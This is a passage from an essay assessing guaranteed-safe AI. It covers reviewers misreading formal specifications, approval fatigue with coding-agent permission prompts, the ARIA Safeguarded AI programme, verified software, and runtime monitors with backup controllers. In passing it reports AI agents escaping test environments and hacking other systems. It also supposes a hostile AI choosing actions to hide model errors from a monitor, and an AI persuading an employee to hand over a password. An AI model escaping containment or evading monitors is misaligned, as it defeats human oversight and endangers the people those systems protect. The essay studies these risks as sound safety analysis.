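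People also misread "until". In LTL, a formula saying that a backup generator runs until mains power returns also guarantees that mains power will return. Half of the students on the course missed this guarantee, as did nine of the 11 students in a later round. Other people assumed that the generator has to stop when the power returns, which the formula does not require. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) contrast these two readings in *Eventually, Understanding*, which presents a tutoring tool based on such misconceptions.

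Approving a specification is harder than translating one formula, because the reviewer has to judge whether the whole specification rules out every bad outcome. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. They used a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification for blue's plans written in signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet it.

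On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them unread would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about the valid specifications but usually wrong about the ones that allowed blue to lose, which is the mistake that matters most for safety. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to look for a losing one. People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

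Most of these participants were new to the logic, all were new to the task, and they could earn at most $50. A professional reviewer with more training and more at stake should do better. Still, the results weaken Ammann's argument that people can at least inspect a formal specification. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers claiming that such specifications are easy for people to interpret, none of which had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

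### Approving out of habit

People may also stop reading what they approve. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. Much of the recent evidence comes from AI coding agents, which often ask the user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests.

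Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. How people respond to a dangerous request is a better test. Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to work with the agent, and partway through each session the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention *approval fatigue*.

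The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands.

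Real users also avoid the requests. At some point, 62% have used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips the checks.

A grid operator who had to approve a plan every five minutes would reach the 50th request after about four hours, and by then might be approving almost everything. Approving plans one at a time would work much better in a laboratory that makes a few new DNA sequences a week, because the reviewer has time to think and refusing is usually safe.

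People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve something larger. Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole piece of work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Many of the rejections may be about style or design rather than safety, but they suggest that users at least read the plans. For the grid, this favours asking someone to approve a controller for the coming week over asking them to approve each dispatch plan.

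### Ten flawed specifications in a thousand

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 verified plans for different customers, each with its own specification, and 10 of the specifications contain a dangerous flaw. All 1,000 plans pass the verifier, so only a reviewer can stop the 10 bad ones. If the reviewer catches 45% of the flaws, then:

flawed plans approved = 10 × (1 − 0.45) = 5.5

On average, five or six of the 10 get through. This may be too optimistic, because Siu and colleagues' 45% also covers valid specifications, and participants did worse on the dangerous ones. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, eight or nine would get through.

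The reviewer will also reject some sound plans by mistake. If the reviewer rejects 10% of the 990 sound plans, the rejections will include 99 sound plans and four or five bad ones. Only about one rejection in 23 is then justified, and managers may start to see the reviewer as an obstacle. A reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time, so reviewers have little reason to stay alert.

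A second reviewer helps only by catching flaws that the first one missed:

flawed plans approved = 10 × 0.55 × P(second misses a flaw, given that the first missed it)

The result depends on how much their mistakes overlap, even if each reviewer alone catches 45% of the flaws:

| Share of the first reviewer's missed flaws that the second catches | Flawed plans approved |
|---|---|
| 45% (their mistakes are unrelated) | 3.0 |
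| 20% | 4.4 |
| 0% (they miss the same flaws) | 5.5 |

Anthropic reports that the human testers approved 910 dangerous commands and that the automated check blocked 800 of these, or 88%. The check's overall success rate was almost the same, at 89%, so adding it to human review helped about as much as it would have if the testers' mistakes and the check's mistakes were unrelated.

Adding people to the automated check helped much less. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Commands that got past the check apparently tended to look harmless to people too. A company that puts a human reviewer behind a good automated one should therefore expect the human to catch a smaller share of the remaining commands than their overall catch rate suggests.

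On the grid, many plans share one specification, so a flaw in it affects all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shared specification has a dangerous flaw, and again a 45% chance that the reviewer catches it. The average number of flawed plans approved is still 5.5 per 1,000, but there is now about a 1 in 180 chance that all 1,000 are flawed, and otherwise none are. The review of the shared specification therefore deserves much more time than the review of any single plan.

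### Better tools and separate teams

Proponents expect people to have help reading formulas. Ammann's revision calls for tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that let them switch between text and diagrams. AI would direct their attention to the decisions that most need it. The evidence that these aids work is uneven.

Changing a specification's format does not seem to be enough. Siu and colleagues showed participants some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. People tended to prefer the English text, but they were not significantly more accurate with it. The hard part was apparently working out everything that a set of rules allows, which readers still have to do after the symbols are translated into English.

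Training has not solved the problem either. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether active learning, a standard teaching method, helps people judge specifications of this kind. Average accuracy was 65%, better than in the first study, but neither active learning nor feedback made a significant difference. Years of professional practice may help more than a short lesson.

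Counterexamples are more promising because the reviewer doesn't have to imagine what the rules allow. A tool could show the reviewer a plan that satisfies every rule but cuts power to 40 homes from one until five in the morning, and ask whether this is acceptable. In the symposium survey, people were wrong 8% of the time when they judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula, compared with 20% when they had to describe a formula. Some of that difference may come from guessing, since a person who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. But TiCoder's good results with developers also came from asking about concrete examples.

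Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs alongside a specification. They also suggest asking reviewers which of several specifications is valid, so that they can't simply say yes. Both ideas address reviewers' habit of approving, but they still need testing on safety specifications. Reviewers can judge only the examples the tool shows them, so an untrustworthy AI should not select those examples alone.

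Anthropic's study shows that AI auditors catch many things that people miss, but it used commands that anyone could recognise as dangerous from their text. A missing rule about home dialysis leaves no suspicious text for an auditor to notice. AI models have also performed less well at judging specifications, and Codex missed many of the mistakes in its own specifications. An auditor built on a different model might catch more of these mistakes, but two models can miss the same ones.

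In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple calls for teams of people to audit the world models, but does not say that the teams should work separately. Even separate teams would also make some of the same mistakes, because people tend to misread temporal logic in similar ways. In Greenman and colleagues' first study, leaving out "always" was the most common error in writing formulas, among both researchers and students. Two teams reading the same formula could easily both add the missing word in their heads.

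Giving the teams different tasks should work better. One team could write the specification, and a second could write another from the same requirements without seeing the first team's version. A program would then search for plans that one specification accepts and the other rejects. If each team gets a rule wrong 28% of the time, as the researchers did, and their mistakes are unrelated, both get it wrong 0.28 × 0.28, or about 8%, of the time. The comparison misses a mistake only if the two wrong rules accept and reject the same plans. The second team should also interview different people, or both specifications could leave out the same hazard.

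An operator can measure how well any of these arrangements works by planting known flaws among the specifications, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its study. If the reviewers catch nine of 20 planted flaws, the operator can estimate their catch rate at 45%, but only for the kinds of flaw it planted.

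## Limiting verified AI to narrow, valuable domains

Confining verified AI to single, well-understood jobs gives reviewers less to miss, makes the world model smaller, and leaves fewer ways for a plan to do harm. The AI then can't do other work, so this layer is worth having only if enough valuable work fits inside the limit. It also does not restrain AI that people run outside that limit.

### Which domains qualify

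Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* requires that scientists already understand the domain well and that chaotic dynamics not dominate it. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow quickly. Suppose the uncertainty about some quantity doubles every day. A range that is 0.1 units wide today will be about 100 units wide in ten days, and a sound model has to treat every value in that range as possible. Before long, the model can't rule out disaster under any plan, so the gatekeeper blocks every plan.

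Ammann also considers the approach less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out. On a power grid, they mostly do. If one home's use on a given evening typically differs from its average by 100%, and a million such homes vary independently, their total typically differs from its average by only 0.1%. The differences don't average out when everyone reacts to the same event, such as the end of a televised football final, so the engineers still need to allow for a wide range of demand. A model of total demand is enough to protect the power lines, but it leaves out individual needs, such as those of a home with a dialysis machine.

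A domain can be suitable for verified AI even if nobody has modelled it in full detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and the hardest thing to reproduce was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. Ammann notes that an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The approximation had no proven error bound, so the robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that they can support a guarantee.

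Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for Safeguarded AI adds practical conditions for an early demonstration. The problem should come in sizes ranging from trivial to well beyond current methods. There should be an existing method to compare against, lack of trust should be the obstacle to automation, and success should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Dispatching electricity, allocating mobile-phone channels and managing supply chains fit these conditions well. The thesis also lists weather prediction and epidemics, which fit less well because weather is a standard example of chaos and epidemics depend on how people behave. Ammann's 2026 revision treats scientific models like these separately and suggests that people may have to verify that such a model is consistent rather than correct.

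### Many narrow systems from one workflow

One verified system for dispatching electricity would have a limited effect, but Ammann argues that the workflow can be general even if each system it produces is narrow. Experts and AI assistants would write a model and a specification for the grid, find a proof and deploy the system, then do the same in other domains, such as a water company or a drug supply chain. A company could also keep its world model and specification when it switched to a better AI, so the work of writing them would serve several generations of AI.

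This is plausible for the parts of the work that AI speeds up, such as searching for proofs, but less convincing for those that depend on local knowledge. HASH, a start-up that ARIA funded to study pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, according to ARIA's programme page. Somebody would have to do similar work for every new domain, because a general workflow doesn't supply the knowledge specific to each one, such as what nurses know about dialysis.

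Plans from separate narrow systems can be dangerous in combination even if each is safe alone, like the repairs to the two power lines. For example, one AI might cut the grid's evening peak by making electricity cheap after midnight, and another might overload a local line by charging all of a delivery company's lorries then. For this reason, Dalrymple wanted models from different domains to work together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in a grid model. But each connection makes the combined model larger, which reduces the main advantage of a narrow domain, that its model can stay small.

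Ammann expects the greatest benefits from domains that protect everything else, including verified computer hardware, software without exploitable bugs, power and water supplies, and screening of DNA orders. If these were secure, a rogue AI or a terrorist using AI could do less damage, even if nobody had verified that AI.

### How much of AI's value the plan needs

When a commenter asked what share of valuable work could qualify, Dalrymple guessed 5 to 12% of GDP. The 2024 thesis instead estimates how much value the plan requires. Powerful AI would run only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until society could defend itself against rogue AI, a period of less than 15 years. During that time, these systems would have to provide more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI could provide.

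The figure comes from a deliberately simple game with two players, who could be companies or countries. Each chooses between safe design and mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1 if it turns out well. Dalrymple assumes a 50% chance of an accident with mainstream AI and 0.6% with safe design. A player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins 5% of the time. When mainstream AI wins the race, the loser keeps a tenth of the value.

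Safe design also costs money while the restrictions last. If it earns a fraction α₀ of mainstream value for *T* years and the full value afterwards, its overall value is:

α = α₀(1 − γ^*T*) + γ^*T*

Here γ is 1/1.0533, which discounts each year by an interest rate of 5.33%. For a successful programme, Dalrymple assumes α₀ = 16.9% and *T* = 10, which gives α ≈ 0.66. One player's expected values are then:

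| Player's choice | If the rival chooses safe design | If the rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching its rival's choice between safe design and mainstream AI. An agreement to use only safe design would therefore be stable, but each player needs good evidence that the other is keeping it.

The 5% threshold depends heavily on the length of the wait. With Dalrymple's other assumptions unchanged, the agreement is stable for ten years even if safe AI earns nothing. A 15-year wait requires safe AI to earn about 9% of mainstream value, and a 20-year wait about 23%. Dalrymple's guess of 5 to 12% would be enough for ten years and possibly for 15. But that guess was a share of today's GDP, and if unconstrained AI is most valuable in conversation and open-ended research, a smaller share of its value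 would come from tasks that can be specified.

The result depends even more on the risk of an accident. If mainstream AI has less than about a one in three chance of causing one, a player gains by breaking the agreement. In a 2026 interview, Dalrymple put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%. At a 5% risk, a player whose rival uses safe design gets about 0.94 by defecting and 0.66 by cooperating. On these numbers, people who have grown more optimistic about mainstream AI should also expect fewer developers to accept the restriction voluntarily.

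### Can a narrow tool compete, and stay a tool?

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it in a varied portfolio of safety research, but thinks its advocates claim too much. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* gives three reasons. One is that a world model only moves the problem of understanding reality and doesn't solve it. The objection about DNA synthesis is based on the same point.

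Another objection is that nobody can usefully verify the weights of a modern AI model, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Even small models are far too large for the available tools. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would make the mathematics easier, but Hatfield-Dodds says this would make the conclusions irrelevant. Ammann largely agrees, as does Omohundro, who replied to the talk in a comment on Ammann's essay. Omohundro says researchers can prove bounds on the behaviour of simpler networks, but doesn't expect this to be practical for the largest ones. Both would therefore check the AI's output instead of its weights. The objection doesn't apply to most of GS AI for this reason, but the difficulty of verifying weights still limits the size of any neural network that the verifier has to examine, such as one that controls a grid.

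The remaining reason concerns the proposal to build verified tools instead of generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such tools could match machine learning at what it does best, so people would still use general AI for those tasks and still have to deal with its risks. A tool is also easy to turn into an agent by adding a simple loop. Someone can ask it which action would be best, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, send the commands, report the result and ask again.

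Omohundro replies that AI does not need its own goals or the freedom to act on them, because a powerful AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved just as well as an agent could. Machine learning would still find the solutions. Omohundro accepts that people could turn tools into agents and sees this as a reason to put gatekeepers in front of the machines an agent might use. Government regulation could help if dangerous AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, but in early 2025 Omohundro was already worried that models small enough to run on a phone might do harm.

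"Just as well" seems too strong, because a company that wants a persuasive advertisement or a good history lesson has no formal problem to submit. Omohundro's answer to the loop is better, but it works only for machines that have a gatekeeper. A robot that accepts only verified commands can do the same things with or without the loop, but someone who wants an unrestricted agent will connect the loop to a robot that has no gatekeeper.

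In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds objected more broadly that advocates argue GS AI is feasible in closed, well-understood domains that exclude natural language, but argue it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Most of that AI works in natural language. Hatfield-Dodds conceded that different people often make these two arguments. Calling GS AI a complement to current safety practice is similarly in tension with calling that practice irresponsible.

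Ammann can answer the complaint, because protecting power grids and software is important in itself. But the claim is then only that GS AI would reduce the damage done by dangerous general AI, not that it would make general AI safe.

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if its designers really had a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, which is what a monitor checks. Hatfield-Dodds was more convincing in calling the whole approach "vaporware" and asking for a demonstration instead of more papers. Someone replied that this was unfair, since the position paper was less than a year old and its supporters hadn't promised any major projects for 2024. The same person expected ARIA-funded projects to test the approach.

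### Safeguarded AI changes course

ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The original aim was to show by the end of the programme that an AI behind a gatekeeper could outperform existing methods in at least one narrow domain, in a use worth billions of pounds at full scale. Dalrymple hoped that this would persuade scientists and governments that powerful AI should run only inside such systems. The programme had three parts, and each was meant to refute a common criticism:

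| Criticism | Planned demonstration | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that experts without mathematical training can use to model and specify their own systems | ARIA has expanded this part |
| AI that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | A trained controller that performs better in simulation than uncertified ones | ARIA cancelled this part |
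| Nobody would use it | An organisation that uses a verified system in its real operations | ARIA dropped the main phase for physical systems and moved to cybersecurity |

The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA stopped an £18 million competition shortly before applications closed and moved the money to the tools for modelling and proof. The money had been set aside for a non-profit organisation, with strong governance and security, to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Commercial progress would probably supply most of the required abilities soon, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would win the money.

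ARIA then reconsidered the applications, which were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan relied on the possibility that AI with dangerous uses would not become openly available, which ARIA says rapid progress has ruled out. If anyone can use such an AI directly, a safer alternative protects only the people who choose it. ARIA therefore cancelled the next round of funding for physical systems such as grids.

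Teams from the first round could finish their work. The University of Oxford (2025) announced that one team, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, planned to use probabilistic models to check AI that manages business processes. ARIA designed these small early projects mainly to gather requirements and draft models by hand.

By May 2026 Ammann had taken over as director. Timely agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely, so the revised thesis put resilience first, starting with cybersecurity. One reason for starting there, which Dalrymple had given in the 2025 interview, is that researchers get feedback much faster from software than from physical infrastructure. The programme ends in late 2027.

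ARIA stopped before it could find out whether a verified controller for a grid is possible or whether anyone would buy one. Its decision still counts against the larger strategy, because the original plan needed enough time for a safer way of using powerful AI to become standard before unrestricted AI was everywhere, and the programme's leaders decided that the time had run out. Hatfield-Dodds had made a similar prediction, that general AI would remain in use alongside any verified tools.

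The new tools may also speed up the development of general AI. ARIA will release them as open source, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train models with them. A proof checker is useful for training because a model cannot pass by handling only the test cases. This training could make models better at finding proofs that protect people and, perhaps, at other kinds of reasoning.

ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's call for proposals, projects could begin on 1 September 2026 and work in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies something for six weeks, an independent group attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. In late November, ARIA's page described the projects' aims but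 gave no results, so the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for has yet to appear.

### What verified software has achieved

Older projects provide better evidence. seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. Its developers proved that its code meets its specification. From 2012 to 2017, HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, built verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter. Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that expert attackers could not break it.

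Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. HACMS is good evidence against this view for software, because its engineers specified useful security properties, proved them and then faced people trying to break into the system. It is weaker evidence for physical systems, because a proof that attackers cannot take over a helicopter's computer does not cover failures caused by the weather or a worn bearing.

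Verification has also taken a great deal of labor. seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, since the effort has usually grown faster than program size.

AI makes both attack and defence easier. ARIA's call reports that in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated as highly serious. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD. According to Ammann's letter, a short script had the model go through the code one file at a time, look for a weakness and test whether an attack on it worked.

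Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, but a repair takes time to reach every machine, and each one closes a single hole. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. In a 2025 test with 12,504 formal specifications, ordinary AI models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third, and models have improved considerably since. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a very widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean. They proved that for every file *x*:

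decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*

This is an impressive result for useful software, but the theorem covers only files that the library compressed itself. An attacker would send a malformed file, and proving that the library handles those safely requires another theorem. Grid engineers face the same gap between a proof and a full specification, and here it exists in a domain where people understand every instruction.

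ARIA's call lists attacks that proofs about software don't cover, including tricking employees, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers and reading secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. It estimates that attacks purely on software account for 30 to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Perfectly verified software would therefore not prevent the other 60 to 70% of the cost, or more if attackers switched to other methods.

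One commenter on Ammann's essay welcomed better software security but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that the leading AI companies could not stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that such a theft could defeat any plan that depends on the developer's restraint. The reply is persuasive, since a gatekeeper achieves little if a thief can run the AI without it. But secure computers only keep the AI where its developers put it, and the developers may connect it to the open internet themselves.

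### General-purpose AI outside the gatekeeper

Most AI systems in use have no gatekeeper of the kind that GS AI requires. People use them for writing, programming and advice, and Ammann's conditions exclude much of this work. These uses would continue even if every power grid and supply chain adopted verified AI.

A limit on deployment also comes too late for some dangers. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that in October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before their release. Concern had grown after security incidents during tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters wrote in December that both companies had disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of their test environments and hacked other systems. The companies were still testing these agents,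 so a limit on deployment would not yet have applied.

Guaranteed-safe AI would still require such tests. Dalrymple's original workflow starts with a powerful general-purpose model and adapts copies of it to write the world model, search for proofs and produce the final controller. The controller may be narrow and verified, but somebody has to train the general model and keep it contained. Dalrymple wanted this work done in a secure environment under a board whose only mission was to weigh the benefits and risks for humanity. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded this work.

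Suppose a tenth of the total risk from AI comes from uses that gatekeepers could cover. Perfect gatekeepers for all those uses would remove at most a tenth of the risk. If verified software and infrastructure also halved the harm that other AI could do, the total risk would fall to 45% of its original level, with most of the reduction coming from the verified software and infrastructure. This supports ARIA's decision to work on resilience first, although nobody knows the real proportions. Verified software would not prevent every harm, because an AI can persuade an employee to hand over a password, or help someone grow a virus, without exploiting a software flaw.

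## Runtime monitoring and backup controllers

Even in a narrow domain, the world can stop matching the model after the gatekeeper has approved a plan. A runtime monitor checks for signs of this while the AI is working, and a backup controller takes over if the monitor finds any. The backup also makes the AI's plans easier to verify.

### Always keeping a way back

Control engineers have long had a design for using a controller they don't trust. In the *Simplex architecture*, a capable but unproven *advanced controller* normally runs the system, and a simpler *backup controller* takes over when danger approaches. Engineers have to prove in advance that the backup is safe, which is difficult for complicated systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement. In *black-box simplex*, neither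 controller needs a proof, because a checker tests each backup plan before the system relies on it:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next action.
2. The backup controller adds a plan for what to do afterwards, such as slowing down and stopping.
3. The checker uses the world model to test the whole sequence. The sequence must keep the system within its limits whatever disturbances the model allows, and must end in a condition that can safely continue forever.
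4. If the sequence passes, the system takes the proposed action and stores the rest of the sequence. If it fails, or the checker runs out of time, the system follows the plan it stored earlier.

An action is *recoverable* if there is a safe plan to follow after it. The safety proof is that the system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one, whatever the two controllers propose. Small risks can't build up as they do with probabilistic shields, because each plan must stay safe under every disturbance in the model.

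A checker could guarantee safety by rejecting everything, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about when the advanced controller keeps control. It always does if it proposes only recoverable actions and the backup and checker can find and accept a safe plan whenever one exists.

### One switch on the grid

The coastal power line in the earlier example is rated at 500 megawatts (MW). The wind farms are producing 200 MW and the gas station on the coast 250 MW. The model allows the wind output to rise by up to 8 MW a minute, to a maximum of 320 MW, and the coastal towns may use as little as 20 MW. The backup controller lowers the gas station's output by 6 MW a minute until it reaches 150 MW, while a station near the city makes up the difference. With the gas station at 150 MW, the line carries at most 450 MW in any weather the model allows.

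The AI proposes raising the gas station to 270 MW for the next five minutes. The checker calculates the heaviest possible load on the line if the AI does this and the backup then takes over. The table also shows the result of keeping the station at 250 MW instead.

| Minutes from now | Controller | Strongest wind | Heaviest load after 250 MW | Heaviest load after 270 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | AI | 240 MW | 470 MW | 490 MW |
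| 10 | Backup | 280 MW | 480 MW | 500 MW |
| 15 | Backup | 320 MW | 490 MW | 510 MW |
| 20 | Backup | 320 MW | 460 MW | 480 MW |

The AI's five minutes would be safe either way. But after a rise to 270 MW, wind power could grow faster than the backup can lower the gas station's output, and the line could overload. The checker therefore rejects the proposal, and the system follows its stored plan. Five minutes later, the gas station's output is down to 220 MW. If wind power hasn't risen and the AI now proposes 230 MW, the proposal passes and the AI regains control.

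A backup lets the gatekeeper approve plans of up to 260 MW. Without one, it had to block a 220 MW plan even on an evening with 200 MW of wind.

### Recoverability in place of a full definition of safety

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a design like this avoids the need for a holistic definition of safety. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system after the AI's next action, rather than judge everything the AI might eventually do. For the coastal line, this requires a load limit and a safe setting for the gas station.

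The design also helps with Dickson's objection that guarantees may hold only for short periods. Ammann replies that the verifier needs to check the advanced controller's behaviour only about two steps ahead, because the system can switch to the backup controller before it leaves the recoverable region. With the fixed deployment periods in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a shorter period makes each proof easier, because the model's uncertainty has less time to grow, but leaves less time to find the next proof.

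Recoverability still depends on someone choosing the right limits. If the limits cover only the power lines, a blacked-out district counts as safe, and the backup itself could cut off power to the dialysis patient. The coverage gap remains, but engineers now have to look for it in a much simpler controller.

### What the experiments found

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters that started on a circle and flew towards the opposite side, so that they would all meet in the middle. The checker required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The backup controller used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system that researchers had mostly analysed with two aircraft, and it made mistakes in larger groups.

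| Aircraft | Closest distance with the neural networks alone | Closest distance with black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

Both systems kept four aircraft safe, but black-box simplex let the aircraft fly much straighter routes. In another test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle without colliding, and the checker rejected 10 proposals during the run.

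These results are impressive for unverified controllers, but the aircraft tests had no model gap because the checker used the same equations that moved the aircraft. The initial backup plan was for every aircraft to fly in circles forever, which is safe only because the model leaves out fuel. Speed could also be a problem. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds. The system chose a new command every two seconds, so a real version would need faster or parallel computation to avoid falling back on stored plans too often.

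An alternative is to calculate the recoverable region in advance. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, did this for small local power grids. They used a function *h* that is positive only in states from which the backup can keep the grid safe. The backup takes over if:

predicted *h* after the next step − largest possible prediction error ≤ 0

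The backup controller also takes over if the grid could cross its operating limits within one step. The advanced controller was a neural network that regulated voltage, and the backup was a type of controller that power engineers already use. In a detailed simulator, the grid stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network. This experiment is the closest of these to grid dispatch, but its microgrids had at most three energy sources, while the dispatch example has 200 power stations.

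Later work has focused on giving the advanced controller more freedom. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, found that learned controllers without a shield were brittle under stress, while safety-only methods were too conservative. Malik's system combines a learned controller with a shield that simulates each action before allowing it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, gave mobile robots several backup controllers to choose from, because a single backup with a small certified region forces the system to switch too early. The robots stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

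### How a monitor notices that the model is wrong

A backup plan that is safe in the model may be unsafe in the world. A *runtime monitor* compares observations with the model's predictions and triggers the fallback when they disagree. Sometimes one observation is enough to show that the model is wrong, such as a meter reading of 380 MW of wind when the model allows at most 320 MW.

Errors in the model's probabilities take longer to detect. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, use monitors that place imaginary bets against the model. In one example, the model gives a robot a 65 to 85% chance of completing each step to the right, but a wind that the model omits raises this to 95%. The monitor starts with one unit of money, multiplies it by 1.1 after each success and multiplies it by 0.4 after each failure. If the model is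 right, this bet loses money on average even in the most favourable case:

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

The money tends to grow when there is wind. The monitor raises the alarm when the money reaches 20 units, which takes about 67 steps if the robot keeps moving right. If the model is correct, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs.

Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones. A threshold of 1,000 units would limit the chance of a false alarm to 0.1%, but the monitor would need about 154 steps to detect the wind. With one observation every five minutes, that would take almost 13 hours, up from under six. But a 5% limit may be too loose for a monitor that restarts every week. If each week carried the full 5% risk independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%. Each false alarm would switch the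 grid to a more expensive controller, and operators who saw many might start to ignore alarms.

Monitors also miss errors. Kurečka and colleagues compared their monitor and two older types with an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities. Their monitor missed 5.0% of the simulated runs in which the ideal monitor raised an alarm, and the older types missed 15.8% and 21.5%. Each run lasted up to 10,000 steps, which would be about five weeks of dispatch plans.

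A given monitor cannot detect some kinds of model error. The monitor in *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) scores how well the model predicts each observation, without considering which outcome occurred. Suppose the model gives each of a robot's steps a 25% chance of failing, but wind makes the true chance 5% for steps to the right and 45% for steps to the left. If the robot moves equally often in both directions, 25% of its steps fail, and a monitor that uses only these scores does not detect the error. A hostile AI that chose the system's actions could look for a mixture of actions that hides the error in this way.

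### An alarm that comes too late

If a gale pushes the wind farms to 380 MW, the line may already be overloaded when the monitor raises the alarm. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, distinguishes detecting a broken assumption from preventing the harm it causes. Prevention needs a safety margin, such as an alarm when wind output reaches 300 MW. With the gas station at 150 MW and wind output rising by at most 8 MW a minute, the backup controller would have almost nine minutes before the line could reach its rating. But a gale that pushes wind output past the model's limit may also make it rise faster than the model assumes.

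The backup's safety must therefore not depend on the assumption whose failure triggered the switch. If the grid's backup relied on the same wind forecast as the AI, switching to it in a gale would achieve little. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends setting a deadline for the response to each alarm and watching for gradual signs of trouble, such as a safety filter that intervenes more and more often.

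### Why monitor a system that has a guarantee?

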